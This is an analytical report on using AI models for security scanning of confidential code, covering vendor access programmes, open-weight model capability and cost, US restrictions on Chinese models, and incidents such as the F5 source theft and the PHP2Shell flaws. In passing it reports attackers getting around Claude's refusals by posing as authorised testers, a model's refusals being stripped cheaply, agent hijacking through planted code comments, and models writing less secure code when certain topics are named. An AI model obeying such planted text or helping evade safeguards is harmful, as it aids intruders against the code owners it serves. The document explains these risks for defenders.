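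Hugging Face's log analysis would fit Anthropic's Defense Access, which explicitly covers incident response. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days, but warns that approved users may still get some refusals. On other companies' clouds, access to Mythos starts about five business days after approval. That is too slow for a team that applies during an attack, so a team has to arrange verified access beforehand, just as it would a local model.

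Applicants for Defense Access must verify their identity, use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require stronger authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys. Most firms with a security team can meet these requirements. Red Team Access requires much more, including background checks and evidence of the team's experience, and Anthropic says those reviews are taking longer than its two-week target.

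Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the main objection to such programmes, which is that two AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) responds that the company doesn't think anyone should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves" and prefers objective criteria such as identity checks. Anthropic leaves itself more discretion. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. The radar firm might therefore struggle to get approval even though its work is defensive.

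Anthropic also offers the results of a strong model without direct access to it. Since August, Enterprise customers have been able to scan code they own with Mythos through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is much less likely when users receive only findings and suggested fixes, and can't ask the model for an exploit. Claude Security suits a firm that wants its code checked, but not an investigator with an unusual log and many questions. Customers also still have to send their code to Anthropic.

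### Verification combined with zero data retention

When a provider blocks fewer requests, it depends more on checking afterwards how customers used the model, so verified access and zero data retention (ZDR) were at first hard to combine. Anthropic's earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, said that organisations with ZDR weren't eligible. When verified customers used Opus models with reduced safeguards in Cursor, a coding tool, the company had to switch ZDR off for those requests, according to its *Cyber Safeguards*.

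Anthropic's programme still requires data retention by default, but an organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos may now use all the programme's models with zero data retention (ZDR) for internal work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible members who already have ZDR can keep it for that model until customer-held logs are available to them. Anthropic's general ZDR offer excludes Mythos.

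The rules also differ by cloud provider. Members who use Claude through Google's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic, even if they chose Google to keep their text from Anthropic. On Amazon's Bedrock, the programme is open only to organisations with an exemption or customer-held logs, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that Anthropic otherwise requires.

OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention (ZDR), especially when customers use them through another company's platform. A security team should ask whether the ZDR OpenAI confirmed in August also covers these models.

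Anthropic's exception for internal work doesn't cover the outside specialists that many firms hire after a break-in. A specialist needs separate approval to use Claude on a client's systems, and the ZDR exemption doesn't apply to that work. A small company without its own investigators may therefore have its attack log stored by the AI provider, unless the specialist runs a model locally.

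## Open-weight models as the fallback: performance, cost and bans

A firm that can't send its code to a hosted model can run an open-weight one on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with its attack log in July. In mid-2026 the best open models trailed the best hosted ones by roughly four to seven months. Running a large open model privately costs far more than buying the same scan from a provider, unless the firm scans almost constantly. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and two congressional committees want to keep them out of government contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure.

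### How far behind the open models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open and hosted models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, writing exploits and taking compiled programs apart. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the attack as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

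A few months can make a large difference in ability if the hosted models have just improved sharply, as they did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scores Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* puts the average for the top American models at 76%. On average, those models were able to run any code they chose with 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

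The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Fable 5.1 won't build an exploit for an unverified user. A defender without special access may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful for confirming a suspected flaw, despite its much lower score.

The next open model closed much of this gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that in September an American developer judged Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. That was five months after Mythos Preview appeared, which fits AISI's estimate of the lag. The committee's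 foreword doesn't name the developer, and any American developer competes with Z.ai. But the committee adds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight one so far.

Most of these tests reward successful attacks. A defender needs the same skill to confirm a flaw, but also has to search a lot of code and write repairs, so the scores are an imperfect guide to how well a model can defend. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a test that is closer to a real search. The model had to find and exploit flaws in ten scenarios. The testers had found these flaws themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. Z.ai's older GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6, although ten scenarios are too few to rank two models with much confidence.

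The hypothetical firm with 100 flaws missed 15 because it scanned its withheld code with an open model it ran itself instead of a hosted one. If open models match today's hosted models in six months, the firm will find those 15 flaws half a year late. If attackers find a fifth of such flaws over a year, they will find one or two of the 15 in the meantime. The hosted models will have improved again by then, so the firm will still miss flaws that they could find, but these will be different flaws and probably harder to find.

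### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can weaken an open model's hacking ability before release, which may also make it less useful to defenders. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

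It then compared versions trained with and without the removed material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. Maier adds that the released model is still substantially stronger at this than Kimi K3.

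Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model is still very good at writing exploits. The comparison is useful because both versions took the same test, though the benchmark is internal and outsiders can't check it. The test doesn't show how much the removal weakened the model's ability to find or repair flaws. It probably had little effect on repair, which depends on general programming skill. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

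That improvement in about three months on the same base model also suggests that Kimi K3's poor exploit scores did not reflect a fixed limit of open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for the scores. The White House's science adviser accuses Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If it did, those answers would have taught the model little about exploits, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced attack requests.

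Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams auditing old code that rarely gets a security review. Firms are likely to withhold this kind of code from hosted models. But Moonshot's test gave the model a hint about each flaw, which a team auditing old code would not have.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The main dispute over open models is about such hints. In April 2026 the security company AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had published to show what Mythos Preview could do, extracted the relevant functions, and gave them to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

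AISLE had told the models that the function handled network data and that the sender controlled a length value. The flaw is that FreeBSD copies the data without properly checking that length, so AISLE had shown the models where to look and strongly hinted at what to look for. Explaining a second flaw, in OpenBSD, required careful reasoning about how numbers overflow. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, explained it fully. The open-weight Qwen3 32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly but described the OpenBSD code as robust.

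Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) repeated the exercise with less help. It ran five models eight times each, first on the whole file that contained the flaw and then on the single function. These are the results for the FreeBSD flaw:

| Model | Explained the flaw, whole file | Explained the flaw, single function |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
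| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8, though it named the right function every time |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 2 or 3 of 8, as Semgrep's counts differ |

A run counts as correct only if the model named the right function as its main finding and explained how an attacker gets past the length check. With the whole file, Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting something else. On the OpenBSD file, a Qwen run was the only one of 40 to come close to a correct answer.

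A file is still far smaller than a product. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that AISLE never showed that a cheap model, asked to find security issues in a large codebase, would find what Mythos found. Fort says the same in his article.

But Opus 4.6 and Gemini also failed on the whole file, so Semgrep's results don't show that hosted models are much better at searching than open ones. Asking a single question about a large text works badly with any of these models. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, ran the program to test their guesses. Semgrep also found that models did better when a conventional code scanner first picked out the suspicious places. Semgrep sells such a scanner, but its table supports the finding.

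AISLE replies that its real system does the narrowing. Fort says the system has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025, including all 12 flaws fixed in one release of the encryption library OpenSSL. AISLE adds that a scoreboard from the University of California, Berkeley ranks it first in three of eight categories. Fort complains in the comments under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* that critics confuse this record with his small experiments. The record is impressive, but AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the record doesn't show what a firm could do with open-weight models alone.

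Small models also raise false alarms. AISLE gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model still reported a flaw. Suppose a firm has 10,000 functions, of which 100 contain a flaw. A model that wrongly flags two thirds of the sound functions would produce 6,600 false reports, which would take 1,650 hours to dismiss at 15 minutes each. A repaired function closely resembles a flawed one, so the rate on ordinary code should be much lower. At 5%, the firm would get 495 false reports and need about 124 hours to dismiss them.

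GPT-OSS-120b was right about the repaired function all three times, which is encouraging, but three trials are weak evidence. A model that raised a false alarm half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. Having the model test each suspected flaw against a running copy of the program is a better protection against false alarms, but it requires an agent and a test environment as well as a model.

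All the code in AISLE's and Semgrep's tests is public, and the models have probably seen much of it in training, but a firm's private libraries will be new to them. A test on the firm's own code would therefore be more informative than any public benchmark. The firm can restore old versions that contained known flaws, run the model over the whole repository, and count the flaws it finds and the false reports it makes.

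### What a private scan costs

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, whose weights fill 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. That comes to about 1.6 terabytes. The Dell server that Google specifies for Gemini has eight Nvidia processors with 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so Kimi K3.1 Pro needs two servers of that class. The estimate below assumes round prices.

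| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers with eight processors each | $350,000 each, in use for four years | $175,000 |
| Electricity | 22 kilowatts all year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 30% for cooling | $25,000 |
| Half an engineer's time | $200,000 for a full-time engineer | $100,000 |
| Total | | $300,000 |

The engineer keeps the model running and also does work that a provider would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and security tests among the duties an organisation takes on when it runs an open-weight model itself.

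For comparison, suppose the firm has 2,000 source files and an agent uses a million tokens on each, or 2 billion tokens per scan. AISI paid roughly $85 per 100 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in its network test. At that rate, one scan costs about $1,700, and monthly scans cost about $20,000 a year. The private servers cost 15 times as much per year. They would break even only at about 176 scans a year, or one every two days. That would require about 11,000 tokens a second around the clock, which may be more than two servers can process.

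Newer hosted models may well cost more than Opus 4.6. If the best one cost five times as much, the firm would break even at about 35 scans a year. AISI's price is also based on simulated attacks, and a code scan could use more expensive tokens. Neither adjustment makes a private server cheap for a firm that scans monthly, so such a firm would buy one for secrecy or because it has other uses for it.

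Open models look much cheaper in AISI's comparison. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. But the open-model prices are for the Chinese developers' hosted services, and a firm that won't send its code to Anthropic is unlikely to send it to Z.ai.

One cheaper arrangement that would suit many firms is to run GPT-OSS-120b on a single large graphics processor, in a workstation that might cost $15,000. Spread over three years, with $900 of electricity and a tenth of an engineer's time each year, the total is about $26,000 a year. If the model found 25% of the 60 flaws in the invented firm's withheld code, each of the 15 finds would cost about $1,700 in the first year. The two big servers would find 21 flaws at the earlier rate of 35%, at about $14,000 each. The six extra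 flaws would cost about $46,000 each, so the big model makes sense only where a single missed flaw could do serious damage.

A firm can also rent processors from a cloud company and run the open model there. Renting 16 processors for two days would cost about $3,100, assuming $4 an hour for each. The cloud company's machines then process the code, but no model provider does, and nobody reviews the prompts for misuse. This would suit a firm that already keeps its code in the cloud and objects mainly to a second company reading it, but it would breach a client contract that forbids any outside processing.

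### The order against DeepSeek

Some organisations are not allowed to use certain open models, even on their own hardware. On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already have. DHS had issued the order in July, so it was in force for almost three months before the public saw it (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The department cited data protection and the risk of malware (Woollacott, 2026, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*).

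The DHS order to remove DeepSeek rests on a 2018 law about security in government supply chains. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) says that the order doesn't apply to national security systems and that agencies can ask for exceptions. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

Private companies may still run DeepSeek's models, but the phrase about third-party products could worry a company that sells software to an agency. The order clearly applies if the company builds DeepSeek into the product. It is unclear whether a product counts as "developed using" DeepSeek if the company only used the model to look for flaws before shipping, since the product would contain nothing from the model except perhaps some repaired code. A cautious supplier would therefore pick another model.

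The order names one company, and the strongest open models come from others. It does not stop an agency from using Kimi, GLM or Alibaba's Qwen. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that a US government website used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations. Zhipu, which makes GLM, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list restricts what Americans may export to a company, and downloading Zhipu's published weights is not an export.

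### What the House committees want

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China proposed much broader limits on 20 November. They had opened their investigation in April with questions to Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the committees also asked whether American companies have to choose between expensive proprietary models and cheap Chinese ones.

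According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the best American open-weight model placed tenth in the latest independent ranking that the House committees had reviewed, behind six Chinese models. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the largest site for open models. DoorDash alone had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

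A security team can usually switch models more easily. A scanner reads code and writes a report, so a team that keeps its instructions and tests separate from the model can replace the model in days.

The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Their 12 recommendations, none of which is law, would among other things keep Chinese models out of government systems and work on government contracts, except under limited waivers. They would also bar operators of critical infrastructure from using the models for high-risk functions.

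If Congress adopted it, the ban would heavily affect organisations with good reason to keep data in-house, such as defence suppliers with export-controlled code and utilities with details of their control systems. The hypothetical radar firm could still use a hosted model in AWS GovCloud. A supplier whose contract requires an air-gapped network couldn't, and would have to use a weaker open model or buy a Gemini server. The radar firm would miss three more flaws for every 5 percentage points of detection lost on the withheld code. A waiver for offline security scans would avoid most of that harm by letting the supplier scan its code with the best open model without putting the model into any product.

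The Trump administration has considered a milder step. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that, according to three people who spoke to Reuters, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb, the main example of such a company, said it runs mostly on American models and uses a few Chinese ones only through approved US providers.

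Disclosure would make sense for a customer-facing chatbot, but for an internal security scan it carries a small risk, because an attacker who knows which model checked a firm's code could run the same model to see what it misses and look for flaws there. The reported plan doesn't say whether it would cover internal tools. Congress has also been working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

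### Which risks a private server removes

John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, says risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure, and he is right about some of them.

| Stated risk | Does self-hosting remove it? |
|---|---|
| The developer or the Chinese government reads the code | Yes, if the machine can't connect to the outside |
| The developer withdraws the model or raises its price | Yes for the copy the firm has, but not for later versions |
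| Malware in the download | Only partly, because the firm still has to check any programs that come with the weights |
| The model writes insecure code in some circumstances | No |
| Text in the code or logs misleads the model | No, though without a connection the model can't send anything out |
| The developer copied American models | No, but this doesn't endanger the user's code |

The last complaint has come up often in Washington. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of training on huge numbers of answers from American models. If the accusation is true, American developers have a serious grievance, but that gives a bank no reason to expect a copied model to miss flaws.

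There is some evidence of hidden behaviour, though less than the warnings suggest. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Such a model might write a less secure patch for a Taiwanese ministry's website than it would if the prompt didn't name the ministry. This matters when a model writes patches. If it only searches for flaws, missing one leaves the firm about as secure as it was before the scan, unless people trust the result and stop looking.

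Such behaviour is easy to overlook. In an earlier assessment, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, so a test in English alone would have missed the difference. A firm cannot test every possible trigger, but it can remove names of countries, customers and organisations before a scan, plant a few known flaws to see whether the model reports them, and have a person and a second model from another country check each patch.

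Attackers can also manipulate a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. For example, they might add a comment to an outside component saying that auditors have already approved the next function. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but this doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 is as resistant as a good American model. Hijacking is probably the most practical risk in the table for a firm that scans code or logs an attacker may have tampered with.

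Weak resistance to jailbreaks worries governments because it helps criminals, but a defender who runs the model privately doesn't need protection from its own requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but answered after a few repeated attempts. The committees report that someone reduced the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A security team whose scans are often refused could pay for the same change.

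### Substitutes for the Chinese models

A firm that wants to avoid Chinese models can choose among several American ones, including GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam. On the older tests in CAISI's assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model's origin mattered less than the rankings imply. GPT-OSS scored 49.5 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 46.9 and Kimi K2 Thinking at 40.0. On CVE-Bench, which uses real published flaws, GPT-OSS scored 42.2, behind Kimi K2 Thinking at 50.5 and Opus 4 at 66.7. These three models are now at least a year old, and Chinese models have improved quickly since.

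The best American open model came tenth in the ranking that the House committees cite, so avoiding Chinese models probably still means accepting weaker performance. But a model's overall rank may be a poor guide to how well it finds security flaws. A security team should therefore test a newer American model, such as Beam, on past flaws in the team's own code before relying on it or ruling it out.

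A smaller model would also need less hardware. Suppose a firm chooses a non-Chinese open model with a trillion parameters, roughly a third as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1 terabyte, which would barely fit in one of the two servers in the estimate above and leave little room for the code. A version compressed to half a byte per parameter would fit easily but be somewhat less accurate. Using one server instead of two would halve the hardware bill to about $87,500 a year. For a European supplier that can't open a GovCloud account, such as the Norwegian company that wrote the radar's driver, running the compressed model on one server would be a realistic way to scan code that must stay in the country. The company would still have to find out how well the model detects flaws.

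## Stolen source code and the attacker's freedom to use any model

Confidentiality rules bind the owner of source code but not a thief who copies it. In October 2025 the American company F5 disclosed that intruders had stolen part of the source code for BIG-IP, its main line of network equipment, and details of flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. Organisations put BIG-IP devices in front of their applications to direct and filter traffic, and F5's customers include 85% of the Fortune 500.

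The thieves can analyse the code with any model they can get, though nobody has publicly reported that they have. How much the source helps them depends on what they could already learn by using a model on the compiled product. Even if the source helps, an attacker may do more damage with flaws that F5 has fixed but its customers haven't patched.

### What the intruders took from F5

F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025. It told US investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that the intruders had "long-term, persistent access" to the systems where it develops BIG-IP and to a platform where its engineers share knowledge. F5 didn't say how long. Claims Journal (2025) cites people F5 had briefed, who said the hackers got in during late 2023, which would mean they had access for more than a year and a half. These people blamed Chinese state-backed hackers, but a Chinese official called the accusation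 groundless.

The same people said the hackers entered through F5's own software, which its staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, against the advice F5 gives its customers. The hackers then did almost nothing for more than a year. Many companies delete their logs after about a year because storing them is expensive, so if an intruder waits that long, the evidence of how he got in may be gone.

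The thieves could use the details of unfixed flaws immediately, without searching the code. F5 told the public about the intrusion on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. The Justice Department had decided in September that a delay in disclosure was warranted. F5 released fixes for the high-severity flaws in the stolen material with the announcement, but until then the thieves knew about flaws that customers didn't. F5 said it wasn't aware of any undisclosed critical flaws, or of anyone exploiting any of the undisclosed flaws.

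A week later, F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) advised customers to update quickly and keep the devices' management pages off the public internet. The intruders had also taken internal notes about a small percentage of customers, whom F5 was contacting directly. The security firms NCC Group and IOActive had reviewed F5's systems and found no evidence that the intruders had altered the source code.

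The US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to patch or disconnect affected devices by 22 October. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's warning in the directive that the thieves could look for new flaws by "static and dynamic analysis", which means reading the code and watching it run. CISA didn't mention AI in this warning, but models can now do both kinds of analysis.

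The thieves may well have wanted the code for that purpose. People familiar with the F5 attack told Claims Journal that the hackers used malware called Brickstorm. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a group that used this malware against technology companies and others, and in several cases downloaded whole code repositories. The paper suggests that such thefts could help the group develop attacks on unknown flaws. The group stayed undetected for 393 days on average.

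Nobody has reported that the thieves used AI to analyse the code, but that is weak evidence that they didn't. If they ran a model on their own machines, neither F5 nor any model provider would have seen the analysis.

### Public code: the PHP flaws of October 2026

Attackers and defenders can both scan public code with whatever model they have. PHP, which about 70% of websites use, is a recent example. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an OpenAI-funded audit. Google's Wiz team independently found the flaws some weeks later, using Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

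*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed the underlying bugs in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) adds that a small team of maintainers had known of the issue. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) quotes the BBC's Joe Tidy as saying that it took AI to turn the suspicion into a working attack. But Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. An attacker with the same knowledge could therefore have used the same models, unless the models' safeguards blocked them.

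Some attackers tried to exploit the flaws before they were fixed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Whittaker thinks these attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. A leak is at least plausible, because *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that details escaped before the planned release. If the attackers found the flaws themselves, the defenders had found them about two months earlier at most.

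The defenders used their lead well by getting fixes to the biggest web hosts before the public release. Arghire reports mass activity soon after that release, while Whittaker says there was no initial wave of mass hacks. Both can be right if most of the attempts failed, which is plausible because the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

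Open-source projects publish their code, but they may keep a newly found flaw secret while they prepare a fix. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several such projects, asked other maintainers on a mailing list whether they should keep undisclosed flaws out of hosted models. He worried that providers would train on the prompts and that their models would then help other users find the same flaws. Dahlman (2026) replied in *Re* that this was unlikely to be the main danger, because the list allows at most 14 days of secrecy and training a large model takes far longer. But he also said that he never puts client data on shared services, and that anyone who receives such material might leak it.

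### Closed code: what models can read in a compiled program

Most commercial software reaches customers only as a compiled program, so anyone looking for flaws in it has to work out what each part does. This makes attacks harder but has never prevented them. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes an advanced group that exploited previously undisclosed flaws in Cisco and Citrix products. Before the theft, anyone who bought a BIG-IP device could likewise study the compiled program on it.

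Tests show models are getting better at this work, though the results are uneven. In February 2026 the software company Quesma hid backdoors in compiled programs and asked models to find them. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found about half, and most of the models also reported backdoors in clean programs. These results may not reflect how well current models find accidental flaws, because the backdoors were deliberate and several stronger models have appeared since. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, and that they had used it to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. These were selected successes, so they don't show how much worse the model does without the original source.

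Anthropic lets any customer use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, so it evidently thinks the difference matters. Keeping source code secret therefore still gives some protection, but probably less each year. Suppliers that rely on their compiled code being too tedious to reverse-engineer will probably lose that advantage first, because a model can do tedious work for little money.

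### How much a leak adds

How much secrecy helps depends largely on how many flaws an attacker can find in the compiled program alone. Suppose the invented firm with 100 flaws shares no code and scans everything with its own model, which finds 35 and leaves 65. If it shared everything with the hosted model, 40 would remain. An attacker with the source code finds a fifth of the remaining flaws. The table shows how many he finds if the compiled program alone lets him find 5% or 12% of them.

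| Attacker's success rate with the compiled program | Nothing shared | Everything shared, no leak | Everything shared, source leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 12% | 7.8 | 4.8 | 8 |

The firm does better by sharing unless the chance of a resulting leak is more than about 21% at the 5% rate, or 94% at the 12% rate. The better attackers become at reading compiled programs, the less a firm loses if its source leaks. With the earlier example's assumption that a provider has a 1% chance of leaking the code each year, sharing is clearly better in both rows.

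The comparison leaves out lost trade secrets, stolen scan results and contracts that forbid sharing.

But a firm that shares nothing can still lose its code, as F5 did. Thieves who took the source from the invented firm's own network would find 13 flaws if the firm had already scanned it with the weaker model, and 8 if it had used the better one. So a firm that expects determined spies to get in eventually has a strong reason to scan its code as well as it can beforehand, including with a hosted model if its contracts and the law allow.

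After a theft, the owner should reconsider its rules for the stolen version. Showing that version to a hosted model reveals nothing to the thief, who already has it, although competitors and other attackers may not have it. F5 already relied on outside firms for its reviews, so it didn't close its development systems to all outsiders. But client contracts and export law still apply after a theft. If someone stole the radar firm's firmware, the firm would still need to keep it from foreign staff at an AI company.

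### Which models attackers use

Most known AI-assisted attacks used hosted models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 the company described a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude for an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. The group got around Claude's refusals by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests. It broke into only a few of its targets, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work. Anthropic's September 2026 report included the operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent directed others.

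OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had shut down more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since early 2024, including some used for scams and propaganda as well as hacking. It found that attackers mostly used its models to speed up methods they already had. Google reported in November 2025 that one group had got help from Gemini by pretending to take part in a hacking contest. In early 2026, Amazon found a Russian-speaking attacker who had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on exposed management pages and weak passwords rather than undiscovered flaws, and generally moved on from better-defended systems.

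There is less evidence of attackers using open-weight models. Google's November report described malware used by Russian military hackers in Ukraine that generated commands with an open-weight Qwen model. But the malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, which could have cut off its access. In August 2025 the security company ESET found ransomware that ran OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b locally through Ollama, but it turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

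These reports can't show which kind of model attackers prefer, because providers see only their own users. An attacker who runs a model on their own computer may leave no sign of which model they used, or that they used one. Most of this evidence also predates the best open models of 2026. Those models trail the hosted ones by only a few months, so attackers now have less reason to put up with a provider's checks.

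Those checks do limit an attacker. A hosted model may refuse his requests, and the provider, which keeps logs partly for this purpose, may ban his account and warn his victims. Anthropic banned the Chinese group's accounts after noticing what it was doing, but by then the group had broken into several organisations. A banned attacker can open another account or move to another provider, so a ban delays him but rarely stops him for good.

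An attacker with stolen code also has a secret to protect. If the F5 thieves had uploaded BIG-IP source code to an American provider, they would have created a record linking an account to the theft, and perhaps shown investigators which parts of the code interested them. A government agency with its own computers would be more likely to use a private model. Much like a bank with confidential code, the thieves must therefore choose between the strongest hosted model and a somewhat weaker one that nobody else can monitor, though their concern is getting caught rather than contracts and regulators.

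### Do confidentiality rules favour attackers?

One argument against rules that keep confidential code from the best AI model is that they leave flaws in place but don't stop an attacker from using the best model he can get.

This is true, but defenders also have advantages that don't come from the model. The owner of closed code has the source, the design documents and the record of past repairs, while the attacker usually has only the compiled program. The owner can test a suspected flaw unnoticed on a copy of the whole system, whereas an attacker may not know how the target is set up and may set off an alarm. Only the owner can repair every copy of the program. Lbath and colleagues documented a steep rise in the flaws that vendors reported in their own software in 2026, which suggests that these advantages matter a lot.

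A strict confidentiality rule weakens some of the owner's advantages. The owner can still test and repair the code, but having the source is less useful if the best model isn't allowed to read it. Theft weakens the same advantage by giving the attacker the source too. The argument against a strict rule is therefore strongest when the thief has the source and can use a good model while the owner may use only a weak one. The F5 thieves took source code, but whether they used a good model is unknown, and F5 hasn't said which models it was using on BIG-IP at the time.

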